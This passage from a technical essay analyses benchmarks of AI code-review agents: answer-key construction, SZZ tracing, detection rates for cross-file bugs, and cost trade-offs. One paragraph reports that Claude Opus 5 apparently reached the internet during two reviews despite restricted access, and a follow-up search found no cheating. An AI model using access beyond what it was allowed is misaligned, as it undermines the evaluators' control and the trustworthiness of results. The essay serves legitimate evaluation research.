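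Neither kind of slice would have exposed the timeout bug. Both start with the changed function, and the larger one adds only the names and parameters of functions that function calls. The scheduler calls the changed function, so both slices would omit the scheduler's line. The experiment therefore suggests that slices help with logic spread over a long function (the changed functions averaged about 95 lines), but it does not establish whether they help with logic spread over several files.

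### Letting the reviewer choose

In AACR-Bench, letting the models search for context as agents changed the results far more than giving them snippets did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision rose from 8.7 to 39.9 percent when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but its recall fell from 42.9 to 10.1 percent. GPT-5.2 had a recall of only 3.0 percent in the same agent.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents become absorbed in other files and overlook obvious problems in the diff. A simpler explanation is that the agents wrote far fewer comments. Claude averaged 1.72 comments per patch without added code but only 0.09 as an agent, too few to find nearly half the issues. The agent's instructions also restricted which issues it should report. Claude Code may suit Anthropic's models better than others, which could explain part of GPT-5.2's poor result.

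With four of the five models, the agent found a larger share of repository-level issues than of diff-visible ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. This is only weak evidence that agents look in the right places, because the numbers are small and at least some are unreliable. Claude's overall recall as an agent is 10.1 percent, lower than its recall on any of the three kinds of issue, which is impossible if all the figures describe the same reviews.

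OpenAI reported a better outcome. Trębacz and colleagues had people assess reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. Repository access and code execution helped on both counts, and dedicated training improved the reviewer further. However, OpenAI was describing its own product, and it presented these results in charts without stating the figures in the text. It also combined repository access with code execution. Running the program can expose a bug that a model would miss even with the right file open, so the improvement may come as much from testing as from context.

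By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments. This is good evidence that many comments were worth reading, but it doesn't measure how many scattered bugs the reviewer missed, because a missed bug produces no comment.

OpenAI also varied how much computation the reviewer could use and measured its recall on issues that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had verified. With little computation, the reviewer still caught a large share of the serious issues. As OpenAI reduced the computation, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. An agent needs computation to search for and read distant code, so limiting it may make the reviewer especially likely to miss scattered bugs, although OpenAI did not report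 results by where the evidence was located.

*Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its review agents access to more repositories after finding that they needed this context to detect a critical bug. This is a real instance of the problem in the timeout example, though one bug doesn't show how often it happens.

The amount of context explains little of the difference in results across these studies. Scores fell in SWE-PRBench when the input grew by a few hundred tokens, while GPT-5-mini fixed more bugs with tens of thousands of extra tokens and did slightly better still when a model picked fewer files. Which context is included probably matters more, but most of the evidence for this comes from program repair and from code slices confined to a single function. A direct test would give a reviewer the exact lines that expose each bug, such as the scheduler bug, and then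 add increasing amounts of unrelated code. If recall started high and fell as code was added, dilution would be a real problem. If recall were low from the start, neither better search nor shorter inputs would be enough.

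## CRBugBench: 1,800 past bugs and where review agents miss them

Review agents that can search a whole repository and run its code still catch bugs less often when the bugs don't show in the diff. Yang and colleagues found this in October 2026 using CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,800 past bugs, 1,000 from public projects and 800 from private ones. Their best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9 percent of the public bugs. According to their statistical model, an agent that catches 70 percent of the bugs that show in the diff would catch about 47 percent of otherwise similar bugs that don't.

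### From a fixed bug back to the change that caused it

Many benchmarks use human reviewers' comments as their answer key. Yang and colleagues object that these comments include nitpicks and omit real problems. AACR-Bench adds issues proposed by models, but a bug that every model overlooks never enters the answer key. CRBugBench includes only bugs that people identified and developers later fixed.

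Half of the public tasks come from bugs that a human reviewer caught before the change was merged. The researchers collected 1.4 million review threads from popular, active projects in five programming languages. After basic filtering, they sampled 8,639 threads and used a language model to discard those about style, naming and other matters that weren't bugs, which left 865. The agent under test reviews the version of the change that the human reviewer commented on.

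The other half are bugs that people reported after the merge. Nobody had recorded which pull request caused them, so the researchers used SZZ, a method that Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. SZZ takes the lines that a fix deleted or altered and finds the earlier change that last touched each of them. Yang and colleagues picked the pull request responsible for the largest share of those lines, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether it had introduced the bug. Of 1,168 candidate pairs, 736 passed this check, and 689 of those also passed a final screening of the bug reports. The researchers kept 500 tasks from each half.

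The 800 private tasks come from two repositories at one large company. The repositories average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the public projects.

For each task, the agent receives the repository as it stood at the time, the proposed change, and the pull request's title and description. The researchers delete all later history and don't tell the agent that the change contains a bug. The agent writes a list of findings, ranked by severity. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash then vote on whether any finding describes the known bug. The researchers also judged 40 of the reviews by hand, and their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the models' (a kappa of 0.89).

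They also checked 40 of the bugs and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have found with the material available. A perfect reviewer might therefore score closer to 92 percent than 100.

### Cross-file bugs that the tracing method can lose

SZZ often identifies the wrong change as the source of a bug. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) tested the original method on four collections of bugs with known origins and found a precision of 41 to 49 percent. The extra check in CRBugBench removed more than a third of the candidate pairs, so the remaining links should be considerably more reliable than that. But the check can't restore bugs that SZZ never connected to the right pull request.

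The timeout bug shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer discovers that stuck jobs run for eight hours and repairs the scheduler:

```diff
  # scheduler.py
- deadline = time.time() + job_timeout()
+ deadline = time.time() + job_timeout() / 1000
```

SZZ would trace the deleted line to whoever wrote the scheduler, perhaps years earlier, when the line was correct. A careful check would reject that link, and the bug would drop out of the benchmark. If the developer had instead changed `settings.py` back to seconds, SZZ would have found the right pull request. The method therefore tends to keep a cross-file bug only if the developer fixed it where the mistake was made. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) lists bugs whose cause and fix share no file among the cases where SZZ falls short.

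SZZ also fails when a fix only adds lines, because there is no deleted line to trace. The after-merge tasks therefore probably include few bugs where the author forgot something.

The before-merge tasks don't depend on SZZ, but a human reviewer had to notice each of those bugs by reading the change, which probably favours bugs that are easy to see. Both halves may therefore contain fewer scattered bugs than real projects do. If so, the overall recall of 71.9 percent is somewhat higher than it would be on real projects.

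### What improved in five months

The table shows recall on the public tasks for six of the ten models. Each ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, at or near its highest reasoning setting if it had one. The last three columns average the two halves of the benchmark.

| Model | Recall@5, found before merge | Recall@5, found after merge | Recall@5, all | First finding is the bug | Findings per review |
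|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 42.3% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 38.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 36.6% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | 36.8% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 36.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | 25.3% | 2.9 |

Opus 5 came out in July 2026, five months after Opus 4.6. Its recall@5 was 24 points higher, but the share of reviews whose first finding was the known bug was only six points higher. Opus 4.6 wrote about two findings per review, while Opus 5 usually filled all five available places. Much of the improvement therefore came from reporting more findings. This is still useful, since a developer can read five comments, but CRBugBench doesn't measure how many of the additional findings were false alarms. An Opus 5 review cost $2.97 on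 average and took about ten minutes.

Every model did worse on the bugs found after the merge. These had already got past the human reviewers, so we expect them to be harder. Some are probably also still linked to changes that didn't cause them, where no agent could find them.

Other benchmarks give much lower rates. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), for instance, the strongest agent detected only about a third of the known defects.

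### How to read the odds ratios

Yang and colleagues' logistic regression works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If an agent catches 70 percent of a group of bugs, its odds are 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.33. The regression assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × visible + b₂ × size + …

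Here p is the probability of detection, and "visible" is 1 for a diff-visible bug and 0 for any other. Adding b₁ to the logarithm multiplies the odds themselves by e to the power b₁, and this multiplier is the odds ratio. For visibility, it was 2.62. To find the rate for a non-local bug that is otherwise equal to a visible one with a 70 percent chance of detection, we divide the odds and convert back:

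2.33 / 2.62 ≈ 0.89

0.89 / (1 + 0.89) ≈ 0.47

With an odds ratio of 2.62, agents that catch 70 percent of visible bugs would catch 47 percent of non-local ones, so they would catch visible bugs about one and a half times as often, not 2.62 times. The gap depends on the starting rate. A 90 percent rate for visible bugs corresponds to 77 percent for non-local ones, and a 30 percent rate to 14 percent.

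The next table applies the same conversion to other features. In each row, only one thing changes, and the starting rate is 70 percent.

| Change in the task | Odds multiplied by | Detection falls from 70% to |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is not visible in the diff | 0.38 | 47% |
| The diff is one standard deviation larger | 0.59 | 58% |
| The pull request mixes in one more kind of change | 0.80 | 65% |
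| The pull request fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.52 | 55% |
| The bug affects usability instead of correct function | 0.45 | 51% |
| The bug is less severe | 0.52 | 55% |

The researchers measured diff size on a logarithmic scale, so each increase of one standard deviation multiplies the number of changed lines by a fixed factor. Losing visibility reduces detection about as much as an increase of 1.8 standard deviations. The kinds of change include source code, tests and build files. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents do badly on bug fixes because they focus more on whether the fix works than on what it might break.

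Repository size had no significant effect once the regression accounted for diff size. If agents failed mainly because they had too many files to search, we would expect larger repositories to be harder to review. Yang and colleagues suspect that reviewing a change usually requires only the code around it, however large the repository is.

### Does the visibility effect show a blind spot?

The regression controls for diff size and bug severity, but it is observational, so non-local bugs may be hard to catch for other reasons, such as involving unfamiliar libraries.

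Another weakness is that a language model assigned the visibility labels. Random mistakes in the labels would make the effect look smaller than it is. More seriously, the model may have labelled bugs "visible" because they were easy for it to recognize. Agents would then score higher on those bugs because they are easy for language models, even if visibility itself had no effect.

Even with perfect labels, the non-local group is too broad to show how much harder bugs are to catch when the logic is scattered across files. Suppose agents catch 64 percent of the cross-file bugs, which make up half the group, and 30 percent of the other half, which require project knowledge or running the program. The average is 47 percent, as in the regression, but the catch rate for cross-file bugs is only six points lower than for visible ones. If the two rates were swapped, the average would be the same,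 but cross-file bugs would be 40 points below visible ones.

More direct evidence comes from SecPRBench, a benchmark of security flaws from a different team. Yang, Yang and colleagues traced 265 flaws in projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL to the changes that introduced them (*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, 2026). Eight agents reviewed those changes, some using models newer than any in CRBugBench, such as GPT-6 Sol. The researchers also had a list of the files needed to explain each flaw.

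The eight agents' average recall was 69.6 percent for flaws whose explanation needed one file and 38.5 percent for those that needed five or more. Larger changes tend to involve more files, so SecPRBench also compares changes of similar size. In changes of two to five files, recall was 76.5 percent for flaws that needed one file and 55.1 percent for those that needed more than one. In larger changes, it was 59.0 percent for flaws that needed one file and 38.6 percent for those that needed five or more.

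A gap of about 20 points remains after a rough adjustment for size. This is the best available sign that bugs are harder for agents to catch when their logic is spread over several files. It isn't conclusive, because the lists include supporting files as well as essential ones, and a flaw that takes five files to explain may be more complicated in other ways. Security flaws in C, C++ and Rust may also differ from ordinary web application bugs.

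### The drop on private code

Detection fell by up to 25.5 percent on the company's two repositories. Yang and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the original score. Only 22.8 percent of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1 percent of the public ones. They call this a significant reason for the drop, but estimate that it explains only 20 percent of it.

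A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Moving from the public to the private repositories shifts 23.3 percent of the bugs from the visible group to the non-local one. If agents catch 70 percent of the first group and 47 percent of the second, the shift lowers overall detection by

0.233 × 23 ≈ 5 points,

which is about a fifth of a 25.5-point drop. Something else must account for the other four fifths.

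Project knowledge is a plausible explanation, since a private bug labelled non-local may depend on much more obscure facts than a public one with the same label. Repository size could matter too. The regression found no effect of size, but the public projects it covered were on average about 30 times smaller, so it is weak evidence about repositories of 100,000 files.

Agents may also have an advantage on public projects because their models saw the code, and perhaps the later fixes, during training. SecPRBench partly tests this by comparing flaws fixed before and after each model's training data ended. Of the five models it could test, four did 6.5 to 9.7 points worse on the later flaws and the fifth did slightly better, but all of these differences could be due to chance. Memorization might explain part of the drop on private code, but the evidence is weak.

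Yang and colleagues advise companies to give review agents written instructions and background knowledge about the repository, but they did not test this advice. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) gives some reason for caution, since it found that such files made no measurable difference to agents that write code. In tasks the agents had nearly completed, the study found mistakes in carrying out the work and no sign that missing facts had caused them. One agent, for example, had learned the relevant rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly. Reviewers might benefit more, particularly from facts they could not find by searching, such as the promise to customers about stable units.

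### Opening the right file without finding the evidence

Yang and colleagues examined the recorded steps of the agents on six leading models to see where their reviews went wrong. In 95.6 percent of runs, the agent opened the file containing the defect. In 80.2 percent it reported something about that file, and in 56.2 percent it identified the bug. The misses therefore divide as follows:

| What happened | Share of all runs | Share of misses |
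|---|---|---|
| The agent never opened the defective file | 4.4% | 10% |
| It opened the file but reported nothing about it | 15.4% | 35% |
| It reported something about the file but not the bug | 24.0% | 55% |

Opus 5 commented on the defective file in 91.9 percent of runs and correctly diagnosed the bug in 75 percent. It was more likely than the average of the six models to comment on the file, and more likely to be right when it did.

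The CRBugBench paper concludes that agents find the relevant code but fail to diagnose what is wrong with it. Its numbers don't establish this for bugs in scattered logic. The defective file is nearly always part of the pull request, so an agent can hardly avoid finding it, but the evidence that exposes the defect may be elsewhere.

An agent reviewing the timeout change might open `settings.py`, comment that some callers may still expect seconds, and stop. The analysis would count this as a failure of diagnosis, because the agent opened the defective file and commented on it without diagnosing the bug. But its actual mistake was not looking for `scheduler.py`.

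SecPRBench acknowledges the same limitation in its own data. In about 68 percent of the misses, the agent reported a different problem in one of the files that explained the flaw. Agents almost always opened at least one of these files, which the paper attributes to the diff nearly always including one. An agent counted as having reached the evidence once it had opened one such file, even if understanding the flaw required the others.

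One of the bugs closely resembles the timeout bug. A change to Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly code, made a function expect one kind of table number, but an unchanged caller kept passing another. The two numbers could refer to different tables. An agent that gave only a general warning about out-of-bounds numbers would have been looking at the right call but missed the mismatch that caused the problem.

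Some misses clearly involve diagnosis. In a nine-line change to curl, a data transfer tool, a pointer still referred to memory the program had released. All eight agents commented on the file, but four concluded that the program had failed to release the memory, which is nearly the opposite problem. The agents using OpenAI's models called it a logic error. GLM 5.3's report even mentioned that the pointer referred to memory belonging to the connection, but treated this as a leak and a possible future hazard.

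Agents can also fail at retrieval, which is clearer in studies that don't count the file the agent already has. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) gave agents a starting point from real development work, such as a review comment and the file it referred to, and recorded whether they opened any of the other files they needed. Depending on the agent, they opened none of them in 27 to 35 percent of cases. For review comments, the files counted as needed were those the developer changed in response, and an agent might sometimes have understood the comment without them. Still, the gap between these figures and the 4.4 percent in CRBugBench is large enough to show that the measured failure rate depends heavily on which files researchers count.

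An agent can also open the distant file and not use it. *ContextBench* (2026) measures this separately in program repair by comparing the relevant code an agent saw while exploring with the code it kept for its final answer. CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) describes an engineer's tests on Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines. The agents often had the right files but failed to connect the changes across them.

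To separate these failures in CRBugBench, someone would have to list the code needed to recognize each non-local bug and check whether the agent opened all of it.

### Believing the author of the change

Yang and colleagues read the records of 20 tasks on which agents had reached different outcomes. In many of the failures, finding the bug required knowledge of other parts of the repository or of an outside library. In a few, the agent saw the faulty line but accepted it because of something the code's author had written.

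One such case came from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. A code comment and the pull request's description both explained what a condition in the change was supposed to do. The condition didn't do that, but every model approved it. Both explanations presumably reflected the same author's belief about the code, although they seemed to confirm each other.

In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the defective line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it. The Yale programmer who copied DELETE to write RESTORE had similarly relied on existing code. Comparing a change with similar code is normally a good way to find mistakes, but it works only if that code is correct.

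These cases show that false comments can have the same effect in real reviews as in Lam and colleagues' experiments on short programs. They don't show how often this happens, because the 20 tasks were chosen for their differing outcomes and are not a representative sample. The misleading text in these cases was close to the defect, so an agent could have exposed the error by reading the code itself more sceptically.

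### Agents mostly read and seldom run the code

A test run would settle many of these doubts, but the agents ran code in only 8 percent of their turns. (A turn is one step in which the agent uses a tool or writes a response.) Opus 5 ran code in 9.7 percent of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9 percent. The agents spent about 75 percent of their turns reading and searching.

Those percentages make execution look rarer than it was within a single review. The median Opus 5 review lasted 35 turns, which would include about three runs. The median for GPT-5.6 Sol was 17 turns, which would include about one. A single well-chosen test can be enough to reveal a bug, so the number of turns matters less than whether the agent tests the right thing.

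Opus 5 found a few bugs this way that other models missed. In a task from yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Opus 5 fetched about 25 old web pages from an internet archive and ran the new code on them. The code was supposed to extract an identifier from livestream pages, but it succeeded on only two of the nine tested. In GitExtensions, a Windows program for managing code, Opus 5 installed the necessary development tools and showed that the finished package lacked a file it needed.

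Both reviews appear to have used the internet, although the researchers say they restricted access to it. They later used AI to help search the agents' records for cheating and found none. Neither bug was easy to confirm from the source code alone, so a reviewer without internet access would be at a disadvantage.

### Asking for more findings and paying for more reasoning

The standard review prompt in GitHub's tool tells agents to report only important problems. Yang and colleagues replaced it with one that asked for a comprehensive review, with findings still ranked by severity. Recall@5 rose by 5.8 points for Opus 4.8, at 1.1 times the cost, and by 5.3 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, at slightly lower cost. Combining several agents raised recall less on average and cost several times as much.

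The researchers say the new prompt encourages exploration, but GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have explored less with it. The model processed 16 to 29 percent fewer input tokens than before and wrote considerably more. Most likely, it had already been finding some of these bugs but leaving them out of its reviews. It may have left out scattered bugs most often, since it was probably less confident about them. CRBugBench could test this, but the published results for the new prompt don't separate visible bugs from non-local ones.

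With the new prompt, Opus 5's recall in its top five findings (recall@5) rose by only 0.3 points on bugs found before the merge and fell by 1.8 points on those found afterwards. Opus 5 already wrote long reviews under the standard prompt, so the new one had less to change.

More reasoning also helped. GPT-5.6 Luna caught about 36 percent of the bugs at its lowest reasoning setting and 57 percent at its highest, which cost 23 times as much. It had already reached 55.9 percent one setting below the highest, so the last step added little.

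Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, found the same tendency when they asked agents to look for bugs in entire repositories, without a pull request to direct them. As Luna's reasoning setting went from low to very high, the share of known bugs it found rose from 5.3 to 17.3 percent, and the cost rose from $8 to $131. Luna reported more findings with extra reasoning, but the share that matched a known bug stayed at around 7 percent.

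### What people catch and what agents catch

Yang and colleagues also compared the agents with the original human reviewers. The reviewers did relatively better on maintainability problems, which make code harder to change later (odds ratio 2.70 in their favour), and relatively worse on severe bugs (0.45) and reliability problems (0.59).

The way the researchers collected the bugs could produce much of this pattern. A bug counts as a human success if a reviewer raised it before the merge, and as a human failure if someone reported it later. Users rarely notice a maintainability problem that reviewers overlooked, so it seldom gets reported and counted as a human failure. A severe bug that reviewers overlooked is very likely to be reported. Reviewers would therefore appear better at catching maintainability problems than severe bugs even if they were equally good at both.

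The researchers took 500 bugs from each group, so the human success rate of 50 percent is artificial, as is the combined rate of 82.1 percent for people and agents. None of the reported differences between people and agents concerns visibility, so we can't tell from CRBugBench whether distant evidence hinders language models more than it hinders human reviewers.

Paina and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing the kinds of bugs that agents reported with the kinds that maintainers fixed. They collected 2,457 bugs in 20 public repositories that existed at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5 percent of the agents' findings but 9.9 percent of the fixes. Code that failed to handle one variety of a supported input made up 7.7 percent of the findings and 18.0 percent of the fixes.

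A panel of language models confirmed as real 84 percent of the agents' findings that didn't match a maintainer's fix. The panel agreed with a human grader in 93 percent of the cases where both reached a verdict. Agents seem to be good at spotting faulty expressions, which a reader can often recognize immediately. Bugs that appear only in a particular environment, such as one operating system, accounted for 10.8 percent of the maintainers' fixes but 4.7 percent of the agents' findings. Maintainers have an advantage with these bugs regardless of how well they read code, because users run the software in all those environments and tell them what breaks.

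## CR-Bench, c-CRAB and ReviewBench: why published detection rates disagree

Published detection rates for model reviewers range from about 8 to about 80 percent. In *CR-Bench-v2* (November 2026), Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1 percent of the known defects. In one half of CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 found 79.6 percent. Much of the gap is due to differences in the models and in what they could read. But the tests also use different answer keys, which list the defects a reviewer should find, and most ways of compiling an answer key leave out some of the scattered defects.

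### Turning bug fixes into review tasks

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) introduced CR-Bench in March and published the second version in November. CR-Bench reuses SWE-bench, in which a model gets a real bug report and has to fix the bug. For CR-Bench, the team instead looked for the pull request that caused each bug, and the model has to review it.

Claude Opus 4.5 first read each bug report and its fix and discarded bugs that a more careful review could not have prevented. A program then used `git blame` to trace the lines that the fix modified back to earlier changes, much as the SZZ algorithm does. The researchers kept a case only if those lines led to exactly one pull request. Of the 500 cases in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked subset of SWE-bench, 174 remained, 63 of them from the Django project.

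Four models reviewed the 174 pull requests from the title, description and diff. They could not open other files or run anything. Each model reviewed once, and then tried a second method called Reflexion, in which it received its own review back and looked for what it had missed. These are the shares of known defects they found, averaged over three LLM judges:

| Model | One pass | With Reflexion |
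|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% |

The detection rate for the same defects varies almost fivefold depending on the model and prompt. None of the four models is among the current leaders, and two are small enough to run on a single powerful machine.

Gemini Code Assist ran as a finished product, and Google doesn't disclose which model it uses. The judges considered 78.0 percent of its comments useful. Each task has only one known defect, so a tool that misses it scores zero on that task, even if it reports three other real problems in the same pull request.

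The detection rate changed with the model used as judge. GPT-5-mini with Reflexion scored 28.2 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge and 37.4 percent when GPT-5.4 was, for the same comments. The share of comments judged useful differed far more, at 41.7 percent with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 97.5 percent with GPT-5.4. Human developers also disagreed about which comments were useful. When three of them labelled 60 comments from GPT-5.2, pairs agreed on between 48 and 75 percent.

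In CRBugBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 23.0 percent of the bugs reported after the merge, even though it could search the whole repository and run code. That rate is within the range of the diff-only models in CR-Bench-v2. The two benchmarks use different bugs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that detection rates will be low in a benchmark that uses older or smaller models, even if those models have good access to the code.

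### Three repairs for the timeout bug

As with the traced bugs in CRBugBench, whether a scattered defect gets into CR-Bench depends on how somebody later repaired it. The requirement of a single pull request adds another way to lose one:

| Repair | Where `git blame` leads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Return seconds again in `settings.py` | The pull request that changed the units | A valid task |
| Divide by 1,000 in `scheduler.py` | The older pull request that added the scheduler's line | A task with the wrong pull request |
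| Edit both files | Both pull requests | No task |

The single-source rule in the last row directly excludes some scattered defects. If a bug arises from two pieces of code that different people wrote at different times, a thorough fix is likely to touch both, and the rule then removes the bug. A bug confined to one function is more likely to have one origin, so the rule is more likely to keep it.

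In the middle row, the reviewer is given a pull request that was correct when its author wrote it. In CRBugBench, a model's check removed 37 percent of the traced links, but CR-Bench-v2 has no such check. If 37 percent of CR-Bench-v2's links were also wrong, a perfect reviewer would score 63 percent, and a model that scored 33 percent would have caught about half of the defects it could have. The real error rate may be lower, since requiring a single pull request also removes some doubtful cases.

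One of the paper's examples seems to link a bug to the wrong pull request. In Django, deleting a database index could crash because the search for the index also matched a uniqueness rule on the same columns. GPT-5.2's comment on the pull request blamed for this bug recommends keeping Python's older notation for sets and dictionaries instead of the newer one, which, according to the comment, appears throughout the change. The pull request seems to have modernized syntax across the project and changed code near the faulty search only as part of that. If so, it never contained the mistake that the models were supposed to find.

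The first filter is harder to assess. According to the paper, it removes cases that need external context, which would exclude many scattered defects. But the prompt printed in the appendix tests only whether the fix repairs incorrect behaviour that an earlier change might have introduced, and the timeout bug would pass that test. If the researchers used the printed prompt, the filter probably removed fewer scattered defects than the description implies, and the diff-only models were tested on some bugs they could not confirm.

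The results don't show how many, because CR-Bench-v2 labels each defect by category, impact and severity, but not by where the evidence lies. The closest category covers faults in how components interact. However, 82.8 percent of the defects are "structural" (mostly errors of logic and control flow), and the remaining 30 defects are split among all the other categories, including this one.

### Human comments as the answer key

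Another way to build an answer key is to collect human reviewers' comments, as Kumar did for SWE-PRBench. Each comment is already attached to the right pull request, so no tracing is needed, but the key contains only what reviewers noticed.

People notice fewer scattered defects than local ones. In the first Strathclyde experiment, students found on average 76 percent of the local defects and 51 percent of those that depended on outside information. If reviewers with those rates examined a project with 100 defects of each kind, an answer key built from their comments would contain 76 local and 51 non-local defects, so the non-local share would fall from a half to two fifths. The 49 missing non-local defects would also be the ones people found hardest. A model would get no credit for finding any of them, and reporting one might even count as a false alarm.

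An answer key made of review comments also includes matters of opinion. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) provides an extreme case. It covers changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. People had raised 1,962 valid concerns about these changes, many of them judgments about whether a rule was necessary or out of date. Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code each reviewed the same changes with the whole repository available and recovered between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of the concerns. Human judges gave credit only if they could quote a passage of the model's review that raised the same concern in the same direction. These rates are lower than any in CR-Bench-v2, but they have little bearing on whether the agents can find bugs in code.

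### c-CRAB: comments turned into tests

*Code Review Agent Benchmark*, which introduces the c-CRAB dataset, also starts from human reviews but replaces the LLM judge with tests. The tests generated for each review check whether the code has the problem the reviewer raised. The paper evaluates four tools: the open-source PR-agent and the commercial agents Devin, Claude Code and Codex. Together, the four solved only around 40 percent of the tasks.

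The 40 percent figure counts a task as solved if any of the four tools solved it, so no single tool can have done better. The other 60 percent, which none of them solved, are more relevant here because a real blind spot should show up across tools from different developers. But the researchers also found that the agents often focused on different issues from the human reviewers, so some of the 60 percent are likely to be cases where an agent raised another valid point but did not mention the one being tested.

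Tests are well suited to scattered logic. A test for the timeout bug would set the limit to one second, start a job that never ends and check that the program stops it soon afterwards. It would pass for a repair in either file, and nobody would have to decide whether two differently worded comments mean the same thing. But a test runs on code and a review is prose, so a person or a coding agent has to turn the review into a code change before the test can score it. A good comment may fail because of a clumsy edit. A vague comment such as "check the units" might succeed if a capable coding agent found the scheduler by itself.

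Turning review comments into tests doesn't recover the defects reviewers missed. It may also favour problems that are easy to test. For example, a broken promise to customers about stable units would be hard to test for unless somebody had written the promise down.

### Letting models add to the answer key

Models contributed most of the issues in AACR-Bench's answer key. CRBugBench objects that issues added this way can't include a defect that every contributing model missed.

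Suppose a set of pull requests contains 100 diff-visible and 100 cross-file defects. Three models each find 70 percent of the visible ones and 30 percent of the cross-file ones, independently of each other. The researchers put everything that at least one model found into the key:

visible: 100 × (1 − 0.3³) ≈ 97

cross-file: 100 × (1 − 0.7³) ≈ 66

Against this key, each model appears to find 70 of 97 visible defects (72 percent) and 30 of 66 cross-file defects (46 percent), so the gap appears to be 26 points instead of the real 40. Models also tend to miss the same defects, which distorts the scores further. If all three found the same 30 cross-file defects, the key would contain only those, and each model would score 100 percent on cross-file defects.

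AACR-Bench also has 391 issues from people, which limits the distortion. Still, the gaps it found between diff-visible and repository-level issues were modest, as small as two points for DeepSeek, and the distortion could easily have made them look smaller than they are.

Enlarging a key also lowers the scores of tools that had no part in it. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* describes a review tool, Greptile, that scored 82 percent in its maker's own test and 45 percent when a competitor, Augment Code, ran it on the same repositories. In Augment Code's *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on real world PRs*, the company explains that the public answer key was missing many real issues, so its staff added to it by hand and checked the additions against the tools' output. A larger key could in principle account for the entire drop. A tool that finds 41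 of 50 listed bugs scores 82 percent. If someone adds 41 real bugs that the tool didn't report, it scores 41 out of 91, or 45 percent, without having changed at all. Different settings or a different version of the product could have contributed as well. (All three companies sell code review tools.)

Some of these tests also overlap. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks*, from another vendor, points out that the tests by Greptile and Augment and an offline test by Martian all derive from one collection of 50 pull requests. Agreement among the three would therefore be weaker evidence than it appears.

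### GitHub's ReviewBench

For results on recent models, the most useful source is GitHub. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026), in *ReviewBench*, presented an open benchmark in October that uses representative GitHub pull requests, an answer key from several sources and a calibrated evaluation. (LangChain has an unrelated benchmark with the same name, which Hollon (2026), in *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench*, describes. It draws on comments by trusted reviewers in one company's code.)

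Several sources are better than one, because a bug that human reviewers overlooked may appear later in a bug report or a model's review. This only helps if the sources miss different bugs. A scattered defect can be hard for people to notice, hard for models to notice and hard to trace from its fix, and then a key that combines all three sources still won't contain it. The calculation above also applies to the extent that the key came from model reviews.

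*GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports GitHub's test of two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on the benchmark's 219 pull requests. With a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model arrangement caught 61.3 percent of the critical bugs. The two models together caught 66.2 percent. These rates cover only critical bugs, so they cannot be compared with an overall rate from another benchmark. In CR-Bench-v2, for example, GPT-5.2 with Reflexion found 45.8 percent of high-severity defects but only 27.0 percent of medium ones.

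GitHub also used ReviewBench to develop the three versions of its Copilot reviewer. Lite runs four reviewers and publishes a finding when enough of them report it. Balanced runs three reviewers and has another model check their findings. Max runs eight reviewers, using three models, and also has a checker. GitHub estimates that Lite, Balanced and Max catch 57, 61 and 67 percent of issues, at a median cost of $0.19, $1.18 and $7.90 per review. It tried Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including outside ones, but Max only on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft. Max's higher rate may partly reflect the code it reviewed.

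Voting could be hard on scattered bugs. Take the rates from the CRBugBench regression, 70 percent for a visible bug and 47 percent for a similar non-local one, and suppose that Lite requires three votes out of four. (GitHub's actual threshold may differ.) If the reviewers err independently, the chance of at least three votes is

visible: 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.65

non-local: 4 × 0.47³ × 0.53 + 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.27

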